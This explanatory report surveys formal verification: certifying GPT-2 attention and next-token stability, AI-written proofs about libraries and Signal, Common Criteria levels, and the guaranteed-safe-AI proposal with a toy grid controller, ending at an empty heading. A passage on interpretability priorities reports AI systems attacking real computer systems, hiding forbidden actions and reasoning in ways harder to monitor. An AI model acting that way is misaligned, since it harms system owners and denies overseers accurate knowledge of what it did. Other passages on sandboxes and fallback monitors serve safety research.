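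Unlike interval bounds, a zonotope preserves the link between two quantities that depend on the same direction. But attention multiplies varying quantities, and their product is not linear. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent the products exactly. Multiplying two sets with 100 terms each gives 10,000 terms, so the paper's tool keeps the largest terms and treats the rest as error. For deeper layers, it approximates all the earlier layers in a single step around the given prompt.

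The team applied this to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The small version has 124 million parameters and the medium one 355 million. Every number in every token's embedding could change slightly at once. The table shows how often the tool certified that a head would keep giving most weight to the same token, or that the model would keep predicting the same next token. An attack gives an upper limit on the share that could be certified.

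| Model and property | Permitted change | Certified | Upper limit from attack | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, attention in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-2 small, next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 seconds |

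In the second layer, the medium model took about 120 times as long as the small one, although it has only three times as many parameters and the permitted change was half as large. The gap to the attack's limit also widened, which the team attributes to the directions it had to drop. In the small model, the tool keeps 128 of 6,144 directions (eight tokens with 768 numbers each).

The 90% in the last row comes from comparing the predicted token with only the 19 next most likely tokens at the original prompt. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and any of them could in principle become more likely than the predicted one. When the tool checked all of them, it certified 20 of 50 prompts instead of 45.

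The next-token results are also not strictly sound. The first-layer results rest entirely on mathematical bounds, but those for deeper layers and the output use sampling to estimate part of the approximation error. For GPT-2's output, the team doubled this estimate for safety. An attack on 150 samples at three sizes of change found no counterexample, which is encouraging, but these certificates still depend partly on an incomplete check. The method has a fully proved alternative, but it is far looser. On a small artificial transformer with four layers, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proved bound, so using the proved bound would have made the error term at least 75 times larger.

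Certificates of this kind can still correct an explanation. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 sentences with a repeated name, allowing embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. They certified that one head's main attention target would stay the same in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the other head in only one. A failed certificate may reflect a loose bound, but the bounds for this layer were on average close to the limit found by the attack, so the two heads probably differ.

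*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how far a single attention head's output can move in a chosen direction, such as towards one next token and away from another, and limits how loose that bound can be. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if all the tokens can vary within set ranges, but it can be computed efficiently if the token that attends to the others stays fixed.

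For the hard case, Ataei's method gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. Halving the change roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the error in the bound to about a quarter. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bounds were tighter than those from CROWN, the method behind the competition's winning tool, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN loses accuracy because it bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when no single input could produce them all. But Ataei's guarantee covers one head at a time, and chaining such bounds through 12 layers would make errors build up again.

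### From a stable token to a harmless answer

Suppose a verifier proved, without sampling, that GPT-2's next token stays the same when the embeddings change by 0.001 to 0.002. By the team's calibration, such changes are only 3% to 7% of what it would take to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The proof would cover infinitely many embeddings but only one real prompt. Someone who can only type text could not produce the others, and running the model once on that prompt would show the same next token. The proof would help mainly if someone could alter the embeddings directly.

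Some methods cover changes that a user could make. Zhang and colleagues built a set around five paraphrases of a sentence and certified some attention patterns across it in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model that classifies text. The set was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small changes above. Ataei's method can compute the exact worst case over a list of token substitutions, again for one head. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) proposes a way to verify GPT-type transformers against arbitrary edits, including those that change the length of the text.

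A safety auditor would have to cover far more. There are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of eight GPT-2 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Answers also have many tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so a proof about the first token does not cover the second unless the verifier follows every possible continuation.

A model that is stable on every prompt could still be dangerous if it always gave the same instructions for making a weapon. A proof that a model "will not help with a dangerous task" needs a definition of help and danger. The same explanation of a chemical reaction could help a student or a poisoner, so the definition may need to include what happens after someone reads the answer. For this reason, some proposals for guaranteed safety call for a mathematical model of the world. An auditor could instead train a second network to recognise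 harmful answers and try to prove that it never flags an answer from the first. That property is exact, but the verifier must then analyse two large networks, and the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network misses.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Compact proofs depend on good explanations, and laboratories with full access to their models' weights are best placed to produce these explanations. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at Anthropic, one of these laboratories, no longer focuses on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

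One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and another is that the team has more urgent work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

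Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made better progress, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. Lindsey adds they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They give auditors only a partial check, because a monitor may catch a deceptive plan in one conversation but gives no bound on how many it misses.

Lindsey does not give the compute that proofs require as a reason, so the decision is not direct evidence that proofs take too much compute. It does suggest that auditors should not expect a complete explanation of a frontier model soon, and a proof counts anything left unexplained as worst-case error. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems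 where they can measure progress.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neuron in the last layer of an early image classifier made sense. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements that leave the model's size and training data unchanged.

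Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If correct, it would remove one obstacle to compact proofs, but a proof also needs a numerical limit on everything the explanation leaves out.

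## Ordinary software, where the price of proof has fallen

Every deployed model depends on ordinary software, including the programs that load its weights, control which files and tools it may use, and record what it does. Auditors may be able to prove something about these programs even when they can prove nothing useful about the weights. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for almost everyone. Most of the expense was skilled labour rather than machine time, and in 2026 AI models began to do much of that labour.

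### Half a person-day for every line

The usual example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel decides which programs may use the computer's memory and devices, so a fault in it can defeat every other protection on the machine. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need more than 2,000 person-years.

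The 2009 proof shows that the C code does what its specification requires for every input, assuming that the compiler, some hand-written machine code and the hardware are correct. The team wrote it for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. People still had to find the argument, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, but formal proof remained rare in industry.

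Kleppmann attributes the low demand for proofs to their cost, which for most systems is higher than the expected cost of the bugs they would prevent. Developers also have less reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of a bug.

### What governments settled for

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, show how buyers responded to the cost of proof. A vendor states what its product is supposed to protect, a licensed laboratory checks the claims, and a national authority issues a certificate. The standard's seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) grade how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure it is.

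| Level | Official description | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against the product's documentation |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's own tests and an outline of the design |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and controls on how the developer works |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design and at least some source code |
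| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design documents in a structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they agree |

Even EAL7, the top level, does not require a proof about the code itself, so the seL4 proof goes further in that respect. Only a handful of products have reached EAL7. They include ProvenCore, a small operating-system kernel from the French company Prove & Run, and data diodes from the Australian company Tenix and the Dutch company Fox-IT. Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, suit formal verification unusually well because their main requirement, that nothing flows back, can be stated in one sentence.

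The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. Microsoft and Red Hat had versions of Windows and Linux certified at EAL4 with some additions, and governments bought them. For EAL6, the seL4 team cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code, which would come to $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4.

Governments then lowered the highest level they accept from each other. Under a mutual-recognition arrangement, a certificate from one member country counts in the others, so vendors don't need a separate evaluation in each. The arrangement originally covered levels up to EAL4. Since a revision in 2014, it has covered only levels up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows requirements that the members have agreed for that type of product. If a vendor pays for an EAL7 evaluation, most member countries therefore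 automatically recognise only the part that EAL2 would have required. European countries recognised higher levels among themselves for smart cards and some other hardware.

The agreed requirements were also meant to make certificates easier to compare, because laboratories in different countries could reach the same level by different routes. But cost still mattered. In 2012 the arrangement's management committee had said it wanted better security without a severe effect on prices or on how soon products reached the market. The level of assurance required was adjusted to what vendors could afford. The certificate does state the level, so a buyer can tell that an EAL2 evaluation involved no proofs.

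### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, published proofs about software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

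The starting point was fuzzing, a form of testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of random or altered inputs to a piece of software and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. For each library, someone has written one or more entry points, which are short programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library. An entry point already contains most of a specification, because it fixes what may go in and counts any crash as a failure. To turn the test into a theorem, Anthropic and Theorem replaced "no crash on the inputs we tried" with a claim about all inputs:

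For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error is an attempt to read or write memory the program should not touch, and an assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a check. Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 entry points, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

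The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all. A proof can cover them because programs repeat the same steps. Suppose a program copies a message of n bytes, one at a time, into a space with room for 1,000, and refuses longer messages. Let i be the number of bytes copied so far. Before each copy, i < n and n ≤ 1,000, so the next byte lands inside the space. This argument covers messages of every length. If the programmer forgot to refuse long messages, nothing justifies n ≤ 1,000, and the proof fails at that step, which shows where the bug is.

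Random testing can easily miss such a bug if few inputs trigger it. Suppose a library crashes only when four bytes of the input have specific values. A random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the crash, so at 10,000 inputs per second a tester would wait five days on average. If the crash needs eight specific bytes, the average wait is 58 million years. Real fuzzers do much better because they track which inputs reach new parts of the code and build on them, but a clean run still doesn't prove that the bug is absent. A proof has to cover the faulty branch however few inputs reach it. Claude found bugs in the libraries that had escaped detection for years.

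Theorem had earlier introduced fractional proof decomposition, a compromise between the two approaches that combines partial reasoning about the code with random testing. With ordinary random testing, a bug that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many trials to find. Theorem aims to make the computation grow with the logarithm of the rarity, so that each thousandfold drop in a bug's frequency would add only a fixed amount.

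The 239 proofs are the successes from a larger set of attempts. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove. Some of the proofs cover code that Claude had patched, so they do not apply to the unpatched versions people were running before.

### The modelled machine and the real one

The proofs cover programs running on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, an open design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Each program has a fixed amount of memory, contains its own copy of all the code it needs, and runs in a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time. The proofs therefore don't cover crashes that occur only when two threads interfere with each other.

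Most users run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge in a remark quoted by Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The security firm Zellic, where Leip works, is trying to extend the method to the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. These have far more complicated instructions, and Linux programs on them usually rely on glibc, a standard library heavily optimised for speed. Before its own code starts, a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V equivalent with a simpler library. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316 in the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor.

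Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a proof that covers a complete run of one x86 program. The theorem assumes a specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. An auditor would have to check whether a customer's computers meet those conditions. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden first.

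Verifying a kernel requires an even more detailed model of the computer because a kernel controls the hardware directly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a framework for verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the help of AI agents. The framework's model includes interrupts, devices that write to memory on their own, and power failures. The 2009 proof of seL4 relied on assumptions about most of these.

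The no-crash property is also weak. A library that checks passwords could accept every password without crashing, much as a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. They occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools can detect. To rule them out, someone has to write down those rules for each program.

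### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prove a stronger property of Signal, a messaging app whose encryption is meant to let only the sender and recipient read a message. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents based on Gemini models, verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. A programming mistake can expose users even when the protocol's design is secure, so a proof about the compiled program covers faults that a proof about the design would miss.

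Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. The process took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), and DeepMind estimates that such a task used to take expert teams years. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole code library, so a fault elsewhere in the library could remain (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

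Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary puts the proof at over three million lines, while EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million. How much people still have to check matters more to an auditor, because Lean cannot determine whether a theorem describes the right machine and the right guarantees. Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, or 65,000, a reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need about 16 working weeks. Reading all 6.5 million would take more than 30 years.

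DeepMind also tested the system on two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. It put each bug back into an isolated copy of the code, and both times the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. The specification is therefore strict enough to exclude those two bugs. The test is weaker evidence about bugs that nobody has thought of, since the people who wrote the specification could have known about these two.

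### How far the price fell

Other projects show similar savings in labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a researcher who had once spent several months on a proof about a compiler later produced a comparable one with Claude. Theorem had AI translate a textbook's worth of formal statements and proofs from Rocq to Lean. Anthropic had Claude write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

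| Work | Size | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler proof | 7,800 lines | About 96 hours | Several months |
| Textbook translation | 1,276 statements | About 2 person-days of human effort | About 2.75 person-years (estimate) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days | Years (expected) |

The compiler proof is the most direct comparison because the same person did both versions. Fermat's Last Theorem is mathematics, not software, but it gives the clearest idea of the computing involved. Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens for it, including failed attempts, or roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents had to read. An employer might pay one specialist about that much for a year, and seL4 took 20 person-years.

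Language models suit this work because, as Kleppmann points out, a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks, and the model can then try again. An auditor therefore does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, provided the theorem states the right property.

### What people still have to check

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they support the point with measurements.

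One of their examples starts from the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 times 5, or 45. An AI tool translated the claim into Lean and, without being asked, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepted a proof of the false claim. A security specification can fail in the same way, since a theorem that no intruder can read a file is worthless if the model of the system contains no intruders.

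In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps groups of servers consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code. In the same benchmark, specifications from the leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. In a separate study, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but its translations were faithful only 60.5% of the time. Having a second AI review the work helps only partly, since AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in one test.

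The proofs about compiled code avoid the Etcd problem because they start from the machine instructions that actually run, so no AI has to interpret the program first. They do need an accurate model of the processor, but Leip notes that every later proof can reuse the model and the proof checker. Each program also needs its own statement of what it should do. This statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but it can still be hard to write. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the part that people must trust was harder than writing the proofs.

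The tools can also contain mistakes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

### Who asks for such proofs

Few buyers, auditors or regulators seem to have changed their demands in response. The aviation rules let developers replace some tests with proofs but do not require it. The Common Criteria require formal methods only of vendors that choose the highest levels, and most member countries still recognise certificates above EAL2 only if they are based on an agreed set of requirements. Anthropic has invited others to verify its results independently, and DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code as research, not as a product. Cheaper proofs mainly remove the cost barrier,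 one of three barriers to verified software that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists. The other two are missing tools and the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code.

Blockchains are a partial exception, probably because a single bug can let a thief take a great deal of money at once, so developers have a direct reason to pay for proofs. After one company announced a formal verification, the Ethereum Foundation listed what readers must still trust, including the model of the processor, the tools that convert code into Lean, and the theorem statements. Any auditor who receives a proof could use a similar list.

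### The software around a model

A developer could now use these methods on the software that restricts an AI system. They might prove that nothing inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, can write to a file outside one folder, or that a permission check lets no payment leave an account without a valid signature from a person. Both requirements are exact, and engineers can design the code to make them provable. Such a proof would hold whatever the model does, including when it detects that it is being tested.

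The same methods don't help much with a language model's weights. The program that runs the model is a loop of simple arithmetic, and an AI could probably prove that it never crashes. But that proof would hold both for a helpful model and for one that explains how to build a weapon, because the two differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers that the loop reads. To prove that a model never gives harmful answers, someone would first have to define a harmful answer.

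Even with a definition, verifying a neural network would differ from verifying ordinary code. Engineers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, which they can spell out in a proof. Training adjusts a network's weights without producing such a reason, so a verifier may have to check the regions one by one. Making proofs easier to write would not reduce the machine time this takes. AI can speed up writing verifiers, as Vibecheck showed, and it might find explanations of networks that shorten the proofs. But nobody has yet used AI to prove a broad safety property of a large language model.

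A proof about a sandbox also covers only the routes that its specification mentions. If an administrator connects the sandbox to the internet by mistake, the theorem may remain true while its assumptions no longer match the machine. A permission check that correctly lets an agent send email will also let it send harmful email.

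## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and what became of it

A verified sandbox limits what an AI system can reach, but the proof does not cover how the system's permitted actions affect people. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending the proof to cover those effects. The group of 17 includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme built on the same idea, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA cancelled one of the programme's main strands in November 2025, and the programme's first applications are now in ordinary software.

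### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

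The properties of the aircraft networks relate a network's inputs to its outputs, whereas a safety specification in this proposal relates a system's outputs to outcomes. Stating precisely that a system "never takes an action that leads to someone being harmed" requires some description of what actions lead to. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should also err on the side of caution by including some effects that could never happen, much as an incomplete verifier includes some impossible outputs.

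The definition accepts three kinds of guarantee: a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that is certain to approach the right answer as computing increases. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee should account for limited computing, so the proposal already allows for cases where an exhaustive check would require too much computing. They grade the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

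| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, which an AI interprets | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
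| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal rules that use neural networks to represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
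| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but searching the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

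The levels in different columns do not correspond, and one system can mix them, for example by combining a strict model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Ordinary testing of language models reaches level 5 at most, so it is always partial. Levels 6 and 7 would cover everything eventually, but an auditor whose budget runs out first doesn't know how much is left. A level 8 verifier provides that figure. A formal proof does not need to reach level 10, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read.

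The group wants a world model because testing alone is reliable only if future conditions resemble the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably low on the same roads. But once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old tests would no longer apply. A model of the traffic could include aggressive drivers before any appear.

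A world model can also be simpler than the AI system. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well can be enormous. A verifier can use the rules to reject an illegal move without an explanation of why the program chose it, whereas compact proofs of transformers depend on that kind of explanation. Similarly, a specification for a whole machine can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian.

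Neither shortcut helps much with a chatbot, because the harm an answer does still depends on who reads it and why. Developers could measure a proxy for harm instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that works well in normal conditions may fail once a capable system optimises for it.

### A controller for a power grid

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, lists balancing an energy grid among the applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A toy version of a grid is enough to show what each component contains.

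In Britain the grid's frequency should stay close to 50 hertz (cycles per second). It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose a neural network controls a bank of batteries and corrects the frequency once a second. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz, u(x) the network's correction, and w the disturbance during that second. The world model is then a single equation:

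next x = x − u(x) + w, with w anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05.

The model allows every value of w in the range instead of predicting w, which depends on when millions of people switch on their kettles. The proof has to work for all of these values. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way.

The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier has to prove that x − u(x) lies between −0.45 and 0.45 for every x from −0.5 to 0.5. If that holds, a disturbance of at most 0.05 cannot push the next x outside the limits. The same argument applies to each later second, so a proof about one step covers any length of time.

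Tools like those in the verification competition should be able to decide this easily for a small network with a single input. But a real grid's state includes voltages and power flows at many points. If engineers described that state with 20 quantities and the verifier split each into ten ranges, it would have 10²⁰ combinations to check.

Ammann acknowledges that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a grid may be intractable, and suggests searching for a certificate instead. One kind of certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the grid and puts all the unsafe states above some threshold. If no permitted step can take the number from below the threshold to above it, a grid that starts below the threshold stays safe. In the toy example, the function is the size of x and the threshold is 0.5. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a real grid, but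 engineers could train a second neural network to compute one. Ammann expects checking a certificate to take far less work than finding it. But the check must still cover every state, so with two neural networks involved, the work can grow exponentially, as in other verification problems.

Another design requires no proof about the neural network. Before each correction takes effect, a monitor calculates x − u(x). If the result is outside ±0.45, the monitor discards the correction and uses a backup rule that always removes a tenth of the deviation. Nine tenths of 0.5 is 0.45, so the backup always meets the condition. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, which take a few lines of arithmetic however large the network is. Control is cruder whenever the backup takes over, and the batteries must be able to deliver the corrections it calculates. Ammann describes systems of this kind,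 in which engineers certify the main controller, monitor and backup as a unit.

None of this proves that the disturbance stays within 0.05, and a large power station might fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include that doubt in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong at any one step with probability at most ε, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

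(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the grid has at least a 92% chance of staying within its limits for a day (86,400 steps). If ε is one in a billion, the chance for a whole year is about 97%. By the 3/n rule, showing from observation alone that ε is as small as one in a billion would take about three billion seconds without an exception, or 95 years. The guarantee is limited by knowledge of the grid, so a faster computer would not improve it.

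Operators can reduce the risk by approving the controller for a short period and renewing the approval only if the monitor has detected nothing that contradicts the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a shorter period also makes verification easier.

### Models of bodies and societies

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered viruses and mass deception. They do not dispute that such proofs work for a simple equation.

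In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a very simple bacterial cell, with about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many for a year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as the bacterial one and never affected each other. Even unlimited computing would not solve the problem, because biologists do not have a complete set of rules from which a computer could work out what a new virus does to a person.

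Societies are even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on where the reader posts it and who believes it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context, so specifying what counts as misleading is as difficult as modeling the society.

The best reply to this objection is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would then concern a program that compares each order with the list, so no one would have to simulate a body. The proof would be useful even though it would not stop a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. However, the same paper also imagines a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound,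 and the narrower proof does not answer the objection to that proposal.

A second reply is that a model can be cautious where it can't be accurate, as the grid model is about disturbances. The proof would then cover a range of things a person might do. This works well when the range is small. A household robot could keep a safe distance from someone who walks at up to two metres per second. More caution can always make the model safer to rely on, but at some point the approved system no longer does its job. If the model also allows the person to lunge at the robot from any side, the verifier may not be able to approve any useful movement.

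Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because a system might succeed by trying things and correcting its mistakes, without predicting much in advance. It also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every plan the system might try. Even if an AI system did contain an accurate world model, auditors might not be able to read it.

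The proposal's stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. A regulator can then challenge them one by one, as regulators do with the safety assessments of other dangerous industries. This is an advantage over a set of test results, although the written assumptions may still be false.

### Measuring where things start

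A model also needs data on the initial state of the world. In 2024 scientists at Google and their colleagues published a detailed map of about one millionth of a human brain. The data took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would have to correct errors in the map by hand. Critics conclude that the measurements needed to model a person precisely will not be available in the near future.

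Dalrymple and colleagues raise the problem themselves in a footnote, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for what remains unknown.

This is a good answer for the grid because the proof covers every starting deviation from −0.5 to 0.5, so the operator only has to know that the frequency is in that range. The same approach would work for a body if biologists could describe a range that contains every patient and is still narrow enough to prove something about. They cannot do this for most questions about new drugs or viruses. The missing measurements would cost a great deal of money, but very little of it would be spent on running a verifier.

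### Guarantees for machines in use

The proposal's critics also point out that no physical machine now in use comes with a proof that it will never cause harm. Engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but this did not cover the parachute, the weather or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and critics attribute about a fifth of the risk to software. If both figures are right, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

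Proponents can point to HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. As Ammann recounts, it put formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the components held up under sustained attack. This is strong evidence that verified software resists hackers in real use, but critics would be right to say that no proof exists about the helicopter's flight.

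Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". The proposal defines a guarantee relative to a world model. Once an auditor includes the chance that the model is wrong, the result is an estimate, like the 92% for the grid. Critics say that engineers can only ever estimate how machines behave in the world, and the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ supports this view. An estimate backed by a proof can still be much better than one without, because the proof rules out every source of failure except wrong assumptions.

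A buyer also needs to know that the proof applies to the machine they are using. Someone who receives a DNA synthesiser and a proof cannot easily tell whether its circuits match the ones the proof describes, and someone using a chatbot online cannot see which program is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would let rival companies or countries check each other's systems with very little trust, and compared this to verifying nuclear treaties. Critics reply that such checks would require continuous physical inspection, which developers are unlikely to accept.

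Ammann treats this as an open problem. Possible remedies include better supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. The expense of these measures is in factories and inspections, so most of it would remain even with a cheaper verifier.

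### Who would write the proofs

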